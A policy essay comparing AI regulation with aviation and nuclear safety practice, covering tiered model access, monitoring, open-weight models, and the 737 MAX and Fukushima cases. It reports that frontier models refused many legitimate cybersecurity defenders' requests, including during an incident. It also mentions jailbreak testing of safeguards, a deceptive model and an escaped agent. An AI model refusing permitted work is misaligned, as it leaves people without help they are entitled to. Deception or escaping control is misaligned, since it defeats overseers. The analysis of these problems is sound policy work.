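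Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offers it to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would answer biology and chemistry questions but keep the cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. The testers with full access include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026).

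| Version | Who gets it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | A weaker model answers requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry |
| Planned biology version | Selected life-science researchers | Cybersecurity safeguards stay on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved defenders and infrastructure providers | Cybersecurity safeguards are off |
| Astra, general version | OpenAI's ordinary customers | Refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, and refuses more for accounts that OpenAI considers risky |
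| Astra, tester version | A small group approved by OpenAI | Full cybersecurity functions |

All three versions of Anthropic's model have the same capability, but their risk of misuse differs greatly. Most users lose little by the arrangement, since Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never needed the older model.

The safeguards seem to work fairly well. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Outside testers, who were offered rewards for finding weaknesses, then spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found no universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test.

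Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such attack, so it tries to make attacks slow enough to detect. To help detect them, it keeps records for 30 days of everything customers do with these models, even when they use them through another company's platform. Businesses with confidential data therefore lose some privacy for the sake of public safety.

OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra can operate tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task it interrupts in another company's software stops without that option.

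A developer can also withdraw a model that customers reach only over the internet. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. A regulator could order a suspension after a serious failure, and every customer would lose access at the same time.

### Who counts as a defender?

Restricted access also keeps useful tools from people who protect computers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from frontier models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face asked closed models for help during the July break-in, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM, an openly available Chinese model.

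OpenAI's answer is a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack:

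| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training still led it to refuse them. A law that only required OpenAI to switch off its filters for defenders would therefore have helped them very little with the most advanced work, though it could help with routine tasks such as checking code. OpenAI designed the test, which measures whether a model complies, not how useful its answer is.

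Someone also has to decide whom to trust. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires legal declarations about their work. Since September it has also required individual members to use a physical security key. According to an OpenAI help page, an earlier trusted-access scheme forbids members to share or sell their access, or to test systems without the owner's permission. These measures make abuse riskier for anyone who attempts it, but a dishonest employee at an approved firm could still pass every check.

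At present the companies make these choices themselves. OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well or favoured its best customers. A government could set the criteria and hear appeals from defenders a company turned away. It would still need to know which functions are dangerous enough to restrict, and the developers learned that from capability tests.

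### The case for regulating uses

Supporters of use-based rules would rather not regulate the model itself. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. He points out that if someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Similarly, legislators did not regulate the basic protocols of the internet, email and the web, but held people and companies responsible for how they used them.

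Perault also argues that rules on development protect consumers only indirectly. A technical requirement for a model does not change whether a fraudster is liable. It also adds to a start-up's legal costs, while a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to meeting it. He would spend public money on enforcing existing law, for example by training prosecutors to handle cases involving AI.

a16z has a financial interest in light rules for start-ups, but Wang and colleagues reach a similar position for different reasons. One model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with computer code. Parents worry about unsuitable material, lawyers about invented cases and clients' secrets, and programmers about security flaws. A rule for the model has to ignore all these details, and what remains is a technical property such as size, which has little to do with any of the harms.

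Companies can also change a technical property to avoid a rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. A rule about a crop's effects would have been harder to avoid.

The hammer comparison works well for a fraudster who uses an AI tool. It works less well when an AI agent causes harm that no user asked for, since there may be no attacker to punish. Also, unlike a hammer maker, a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it afterwards.

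Wang and colleagues allow exceptions. They would accept rules aimed at the technology if rules on use can't practically deal with the danger, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits exceed its costs. Nuclear safety is one of their examples, because a ban on causing contamination is little help after a meltdown. They suggest that filters against intimate deepfakes and some controls on biological risk might also qualify.

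For biological weapons, regulators would also look beyond AI. An attacker needs a plan, genetic data, physical materials, a laboratory and a way to release the result. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers, and these controls may stop an attacker even if a model supplies the knowledge. Regulators would have to check whether AI weakens the controls, for example by finding a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody screens.

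### When the burden falls on users

A list of regulated uses can go out of date as quickly as a list of dangerous abilities. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In May 2024, soon after legislators passed it, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, and a researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model how he felt. Dean Ball asked in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European schools. It probably had not, since the ban on selling and installing applies to systems meant to infer emotions, but a teacher who asked the model how a pupil felt might break the law.

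Ball prefers rules on conduct, such as laws against fraud and theft, which apply whatever tool the offender uses. He sees no obvious reason to forbid software from guessing someone's mood from their face, since a person may lawfully do the same. Perault's examples are also mostly rules on conduct, so his argument offers little support for regulating a long list of applications.

Such lists can also create a great deal of paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It covered the developers, distributors and business users of any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities, including banking, health care, education and jobs. Each would have had to write a risk management plan and an assessment of the system's effects. Bills with the same basic framework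 appeared in at least a dozen states.

The word "decision" caused difficulty because it covered small choices that led to a larger one. Suppose a medium-sized company advertises a job on social media. The site's software chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. The company might need an assessment to post the advertisement, and perhaps another if a chatbot helped write the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but the bill exempted small firms as users.

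They expect such duties to discourage companies from adopting AI, or to leave senior managers in control of its use, even though ordinary employees often find the best uses by experimenting. Users would also have to answer technical questions about a model they didn't build and can't inspect. If a model's training had made it likely to deceive people, its user might be the first victim, so it makes little sense to make that person responsible for preventing the deception.

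But HB 1709 was an especially broad bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments may be reasonable when a bank or insurer lets AI decide on loans or claims. A law limited to those final decisions would avoid the job advertisement problem but do nothing about hacking or biological weapons.

### Should the law treat AI as it treats people?

Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded Databricks and several other technology companies, objects to relying on pre-release tests. Everyone is capable of committing a crime, he writes, yet governments don't lock everyone up as a precaution. They punish harmful acts and supervise risky activities. He thinks AI should be regulated the same way because nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting that a general system will encounter. For example, a tester can't check what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

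He proposes an "AI Safety Management System", similar to the safety management that airlines already practise. Independent assessors would keep examining how AI systems behave in real use, and tests before release would be a minimum standard. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

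The proposal addresses a weakness of testing, but its comparison with people has limits. Keeping a model off the market doesn't take away anyone's liberty as prison does. Two of Stoica's examples of sensible regulation, driving and medicine, require people to pass a test before they start. Punishment works partly because people fear it, but a model has no money to lose, so liability has to influence the company behind it.

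The number of copies deployed also matters. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. A person with the same error rate who did 100 tasks a day would make one such mistake about every four years of work. If 10,000 copies of the model each did 100 tasks a day, they would make about ten a day, and a company that took three days to notice and repair the fault would have about 30 to deal with.

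If each mistake is a wrong refund of $100, the damage comes to $3,000, and continuous assessment has worked very well, because the company found in three days a fault that might have taken years to show up in one employee, and it can correct every copy at once. If each mistake wipes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, thirty hospitals lose their records permanently. Stoica's method works best for frequent harms that someone can repair, but when harms are rare and permanent, regulators may not learn of the danger until the disaster happens.

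Under Stoica's second principle, whatever is illegal for a person should remain illegal when AI does it or makes it possible, but regulation shouldn't go further. It is generally lawful for a person to know how a cyberattack works, so on a strict reading, a government could not require the safeguards on Fable 5 until someone used that knowledge to commit a crime. Stoica's support for testing before release suggests that he would allow something stricter, but he doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails.

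### Use inside the company

Rules on products also don't cover models that only a developer's own staff use, and that use is now considerable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and that the tenth of researchers who used them most each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents completed about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

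Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a danger that could arise even if a developer sells nothing. The developer might have a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has some. Each might seem acceptable alone, but together they could be dangerous.

Even laws meant to cover the most advanced models can leave doubt about what companies must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear.

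Legislators can close much of this gap by defining deployment to include internal use. OpenAI already requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and a law could require the same of other developers. The law would also have to cover training, because a model that can operate tools can do damage before anyone decides to deploy it.

### Models that anyone can download

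Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can check users' identities or withdraw the model, and Stoica's assessors would have no central record of its behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model first matched the best open model's score. The latest estimate in *Open-weight models*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, puts open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August the UK AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

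The gap is smaller for general ability. In May, Epoch AI found that it had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says this was slightly wider than in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese developers are finding it harder to get advanced chips and to distil American models.

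These figures roughly indicate how much time access controls can give defenders. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one with similar skills would appear in March or April 2027, and anyone could then use it without joining Daybreak. The estimate could easily be wrong, since the gap describes past models and Astra was an unusually large improvement. But defenders with early access should plan on having months rather than years to repair their systems.

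A government could control whether developers publish a model's weights. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they release the weights. A rule on publication would need a capability test, because a regulator can't otherwise tell which models are too dangerous to publish. It would also need to apply abroad, because nearly all of the largest and most capable open models in 2026 came from China, according to the research firm RedMonk, cited by @IT.

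The White House hinted in July that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies soon signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Such a ban would bind law-abiding businesses, but a criminal could still download the models' weights.

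## What does aviation safety show about learning from accidents?

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that people can make a dangerous technology safe by correcting one failure after another. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, a regulator orders a correction, and crashes with that cause become rare. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. At that rate, about 3 percent of the original risk remains.

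But besides learning from crashes, aviation regulators approve each aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and they collect evidence of danger from flights that land safely. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show the danger of approving a design poorly and relying on later correction to keep passengers safe.

### Approval before anyone buys a ticket

A new design needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of that type of aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. The manufacturer works out how each system could fail and what would happen next. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure has to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives approximate limits for manufacturers that calculate probabilities:

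| Class of failure | Possible consequences | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

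The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They wanted Concorde to do better than that. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible system failures that could destroy it and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance, or one per billion flight hours.

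Manufacturers can't confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, because by the rule of three that would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is wrong if one event, such as a fire, can disable both parts, so manufacturers have to look for shared causes. The FAA also does not accept a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. A low calculated failure rate isn't enough if experience shows that the failure does happen.

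AI developers can't yet do this kind of calculation. A model's weights don't have known failure rates as aircraft parts do, and its safeguards may not be independent, since one cleverly worded request might get past both the trained refusal and the filter. If a law allowed no more than one catastrophe in a billion queries, nobody could show that a model complied. Regulators could more easily borrow the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, by refusing to let a developer rely on only one safeguard against a severe harm.

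### Crashes, near misses and binding orders

After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes. It can't require them, but the Federal Aviation Administration can. It does so by issuing an airworthiness directive, which is an order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. A directive may require airlines to replace a part, inspect it regularly or change what pilots do. Each directive addresses a specific failure and applies to every aircraft of that type on the US register.

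Crashes are too rare to reveal most dangers, so the FAA also wants to hear about mistakes that hurt nobody. In the late 1990s it began voluntary reporting programmes that don't punish people for honest errors. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that in 2017 landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. The pilots reported the mistake themselves and said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the next crew could have made the same mistake. Pilots who feared for their licences might not have reported it. The FAA still takes legal action against reckless behaviour and against companies that refuse to cooperate.

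Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has also needed a safety management system, the ongoing process that Stoica wants AI companies to copy. The airline looks for hazards, judges how serious they are, acts on them and checks whether the action worked. For example, if an aircraft's tail strikes the runway during take-off because too many passengers are sitting at the back, the airline examines every step of loading and weighing, gives the cabin crew a new checklist, and shares the change with the FAA, whose inspectors then check that it helps. The 2018 requirement did not cover manufacturers such as Boeing.

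### How much safer did flying become?

The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to find the greatest dangers and agree on measures against them. According to the FAA, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008.

Fatality risk is a person's chance of dying in an accident on a randomly chosen flight. Analysts calculate it by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident and dividing by the total number of flights, according to the *Fatality Risk Overview* from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. A crash that kills everyone on board therefore counts as much as four crashes that each kill a quarter of those on board, and it counts the same for a full commuter plane as for a full jumbo jet.

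The government originally aimed to cut fatal accidents per million flight hours, rather than fatality risk, by 80 percent by 2007, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Fatality risk also falls when accidents stay as frequent but more people survive them, and that seems to be part of what happened. From 1987 to 2000, ICAO counts 77 accidents that killed someone on board or destroyed the aircraft, with deaths equivalent to losing everyone on board in 43.9 of them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 such accidents over a longer period, with deaths equivalent to losing everyone on board in 13.9. If the two counts use the same definitions, the yearly number of accidents fell by about half, and the average share of people killed in each fell by more than half. Neither figure adjusts for the number of flights.

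Nobody can say how much of the 83 percent fall was due to the Safety Team. The FAA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The long-term trend that Werfelman reports would have produced a fall of about 50 percent in ten years anyway, though it may cover different flights. Fatal crashes are also so rare that choosing a different first or last year could change the result considerably.

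One reason for the success is that most of the deaths had only a few causes. In the earlier period, two of eleven accident categories made up 80 percent of the fatality risk: loss of control in flight, and crashes in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that alert pilots to nearby terrain have almost eliminated the second kind in US passenger flights. No one has shown that the failures of general-purpose AI are this concentrated.

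The warning systems themselves needed correction, because they sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger and pilots began to take them less seriously. Airlines pool their safety data in a programme that covers 99 percent of US commercial airline operations, and voluntary reports to it revealed the problem. The Safety Team then developed two measures to reduce the false alarms.

### How Boeing and the FAA assessed the 737 MAX

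The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing wanted it to handle like the previous 737 so that airlines could save on pilot training. It therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

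*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, pilots are expected to react to that kind of fault within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about the test.

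In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more power over the aircraft. The company had already finished its assessment of single and multiple failures, and decided that the redesign didn't require a new one. That June, Boeing engineers asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

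A design in which one broken sensor could bring down an aircraft seems to violate the ban on catastrophic single failures. A Boeing official later told American Airlines' pilots that the company disagreed because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". By that reasoning, a sensor failure was not catastrophic because the crew would act as the backup, but Boeing hadn't told the crew that MCAS existed.

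### The first correction and the second crash

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying to Jakarta had to fight MCAS after a mechanic installed a faulty sensor. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them to flip two switches that cut power to the moving part of the tail. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record that they had used the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

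Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how crews should respond to false sensor readings. The FAA then issued an emergency airworthiness directive that corrected the crew's procedure. The agency had removed a reference to MCAS from the draft, but pilots learned about the software later that month.

The directive had some basis, since the same switches had saved the earlier flight. But that crew had needed a third pilot to notice what was happening, and the directive left MCAS dependent on one sensor and able to activate repeatedly. It also still relied on pilots reacting in time, which a Boeing test had given reason to doubt.

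The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing considered a redesign, despite an analysis of the risk of further crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses that analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". On 27 November Boeing told the American Airlines pilots that the new software might take about six weeks. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019 and had not finished it by 10 March, when a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed 132 days after the first crash, killing 157 people.

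Regulators grounded the MAX within days. By December 2019 Boeing had about 400 finished aircraft in storage. The MAX was still out of service when the committee reported in September 2020, 22 months after the six-week estimate.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, took this as proof that the rules needed repair. It also blamed the FAA's closeness to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing". Boeing employees did some of the design checks for the FAA, and 39 percent of them said in a 2016 survey that they had experienced undue pressure from colleagues or managers.

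Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required the FAA, among other things, to emphasise that manufacturers must clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. The FAA put this into its guidance in August 2024. This correction changed what manufacturers have to show before their aircraft carry passengers, whereas the first changed what pilots did after a failure.

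AI developers also count on people as a backup, as OpenAI does when its monitors raise an alert about Astra. A regulator that had learned from the MAX would ask for measurements of how quickly staff respond, including at night and after a week of false alarms. It would also ask for a new safety assessment whenever the developer gave a model more tools or permissions.

Independent checks of this kind need money and legal powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an AI agency modelled on the FAA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) points out that aviation and the other critical British industries it examined all have statutory regulators rather than relying on voluntary standards alone. Britain's aviation regulator had about 1,270 staff and £140 million a year, while the government had committed £100 million over 18 months to its new AI taskforce.

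### When can people afford to learn from failures?

The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that AI has no perfect analogue. Four features of aviation seem essential to its method of learning from accidents: society can survive the failures, investigators can trace the causes, the aircraft share a stable design, and a correction can reach the whole fleet. General-purpose AI has these features for only some failures.

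The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but regulators, courts and airlines kept functioning and could act on what they learned. They might not be able to after an engineered pandemic. Aircraft also tend to fail one at a time, because even a bad design usually needs a local trigger such as a broken sensor. But someone who finds a jailbreak can use it on thousands of copies of a model within hours, before anyone has begun to investigate. AI also has near misses, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, and governments can learn from those if developers report them.

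Investigators traced the Lion Air sensor to the mechanic who fitted it, the aircraft it came from and the Florida workshop that had rebuilt it. The FAA later revoked the workshop's certificate. AI developers who keep logs can give an exact copy of the model the same request a thousand times, whereas crash investigators can't repeat an accident with the same aircraft. Even so, developers may know precisely what happened without knowing why. If the harm came from a downloaded model, there may be no log.

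Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects many later flights. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced GPT-5.6 as its flagship after about two months. Some lessons carry over to the next model, but new abilities can cause failures that were impossible in earlier models. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a modest redesign can invalidate an old safety assessment. Attackers also change their methods after developers patch an AI model, while hazards such as mountains stay the same after airlines install terrain warnings.

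AI's clearest advantage over aviation is that corrections are easier to distribute. An airworthiness directive binds every US operator, but someone still has to alter each aircraft or instruct each crew. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can change the model or its filters once, and every customer has the new version immediately. It can also suspend a model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A faulty update would spread just as fast, though, so developers should try a correction on a small share of users first and repeat the relevant safety tests.

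None of this helps with models that people have already downloaded. An airline wants to repair a dangerous aircraft because its own crew and passengers are on board, but someone who downloaded a model to commit fraud has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse to help.

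## What does nuclear regulation show about limits set before an accident?

Nuclear regulators had far fewer accidents to learn from than aviation regulators did, and a single bad one could contaminate a whole region, so they had to decide in advance what a reactor must withstand. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making those accidents acceptably unlikely, and containing the effects if one happened. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inherited that approach. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both involved dangers that regulators had given too little weight.

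### Accidents that a plant must survive

A design-basis accident is a hypothetical accident that designers must show their plant can handle. For example, they assume that the largest cooling pipe bursts, and show that emergency pumps would still keep the reactor's core from melting. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that early regulators used this method because they had too little operating experience to calculate how likely accidents were. They made pessimistic assumptions instead, and never directly answered "how safe is safe enough?"

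Since 1971, American rules have required designers of nuclear plants to consider the worst floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards recorded in the area, and to add a margin because the records are short. Suppose the highest recorded flood reached 4 metres, so the plant has a 5-metre wall. An inspector can easily check the wall, but nobody has had to work out what a 6-metre flood would do. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of its own rules, warns of a "cliff-edge" effect, in which slightly higher water has much worse consequences.

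Defence in depth protects the public when an assumption like this turns out to be wrong. The plant has several independent layers of protection, so safety never depends on only one. If the flood wall fails, emergency equipment should still cool the core. If the core melts anyway, a sealed building should hold in most of the radioactive material, and the authorities should have an evacuation plan.

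### When the barriers fail together

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers start with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and follow each way the plant's equipment and staff might respond. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the paths that end in a damaged core.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 10 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and a battery-powered pump that fails 1 time in 10. Any one of the three can keep the core cool. If their failures are independent, the yearly probability of losing all cooling is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in a million.

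But all three backups are in the basement, and once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and drowns them all. The real risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a thousand times higher than the multiplication suggested. The owner could respond by buying another backup or by moving one of the existing ones:

| Arrangement | Yearly risk from separate failures | Yearly risk from the flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
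| Three backups in the basement | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth backup in the basement, which fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three backups, with one generator on high ground | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |

Adding a fourth backup barely reduces the risk, while moving one generator cuts it about ninetyfold. An AI developer that adds a second filter trained on the same examples as the first may gain as little as the owner who adds another pump in the basement.

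### Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. It indicated that small leaks and ordinary breakdowns, combined with human error, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the sudden burst of a large pipe, because they happen much more often. Regulators had focused mostly on large pipe bursts.

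On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. It found that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not interfered with it, and that the main problems lay with people and organisations. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reports that the operators'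 training had met the NRC's standards, which the commission called "shallow". The commission therefore wanted stricter government standards, but it also told the industry to set and enforce its own, since meeting the regulations doesn't guarantee safety.

The NRC responded with about 120 actions per plant. Many were specific fixes, such as an instrument that shows directly whether the relief valve is open. According to Miller and colleagues, the NRC did not yet have a structured way to review such proposals, and it later removed some of the changes because they did little to improve safety.

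The industry also founded a body to inspect its own plants and share lessons between them. During the 1980s, companies rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to what their instruments showed without first working out which accident was happening. Unlike a better valve indicator, which helps only when a valve sticks, the new procedures could help in accidents that nobody had imagined.

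The NRC was more hesitant about risk assessment. It encouraged plant owners to use the new method to look for weaknesses but didn't require them to. In 2011 the law still didn't require most existing plants to maintain a risk assessment, though all of them had one.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The accident also led the NRC to decide how much risk the public should bear, and it adopted safety goals in 1986. The first goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, for example, reactor accidents should add at most 5 deaths per 10 million. The second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths.

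The NRC says these are goals, not limits, so a plant doesn't break the law by missing one. They matter mainly because they shaped the guidelines NRC staff use to decide whether a new requirement is worthwhile.

In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a more practical measure, a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For 100 reactors, that limit is about one melt a century. By the rule of three, they would have to run for 300 years without a melt to show with 95% confidence that they met it.

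The committee doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that a plant did far better than this, because the risks from earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures are hard to calculate. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melt could lead to a large release of radioactive material. Under that rule, an owner who considered a melt almost impossible would still need a good containment building. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to limit what an escaped agent can reach, even if the developer calculates that an escape is very unlikely.

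A safety goal based on deaths can miss other kinds of disaster. Four months after Fukushima, the NRC's reviewers expected no significant health effects from the radiation, but more than 100,000 people had left their homes. In the *Commission Voting Record* (2014), NRC chair Allison Macfarlane argued that regulators should look beyond radiation doses to the financial, ecological and social damage an accident could do. Similarly, a limit on deaths caused by AI would not cover an attack that closed a country's banks for a month.

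### Fukushima and the patchwork

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed was far higher than the plant was designed to withstand, and it flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. As in the basement example, one event disabled several layers of protection.

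*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance before the accident, in which important safety problems persisted while regulators and plant owners followed the formal procedures.

The NRC asked Miller and five other senior staff to review American rules. They concluded that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that its plants could keep running. But they described the rules as a "patchwork" that the NRC had built up over decades. In the 1980s, for instance, regulators realised that a plant might lose all its alternating-current power, and they wrote a rule for that. But they didn't add the event to the list of design-basis accidents, and the equipment for dealing with it didn't have to meet the usual quality standards. Plans for managing a melting core were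 voluntary.

Inspectors therefore paid less attention to rules outside the design basis and very little to voluntary measures, which gave them no requirement to inspect against. Flood protection also depended on when a plant had received its licence, and some owners relied too heavily on sandbags and temporary walls. Published AI safety policies have a similar weakness while they remain voluntary, because no inspector can order a company to follow them.

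The reviewers' first recommendation was to replace the patchwork with a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework". The NRC would adopt a policy that made protection against events beyond the design basis essential to adequate safety, and then write it into the regulations. It would also change its guidelines so that cost and risk calculations didn't outweigh defence in depth, and check whether it needed new rules to address weaknesses that plant owners had already found.

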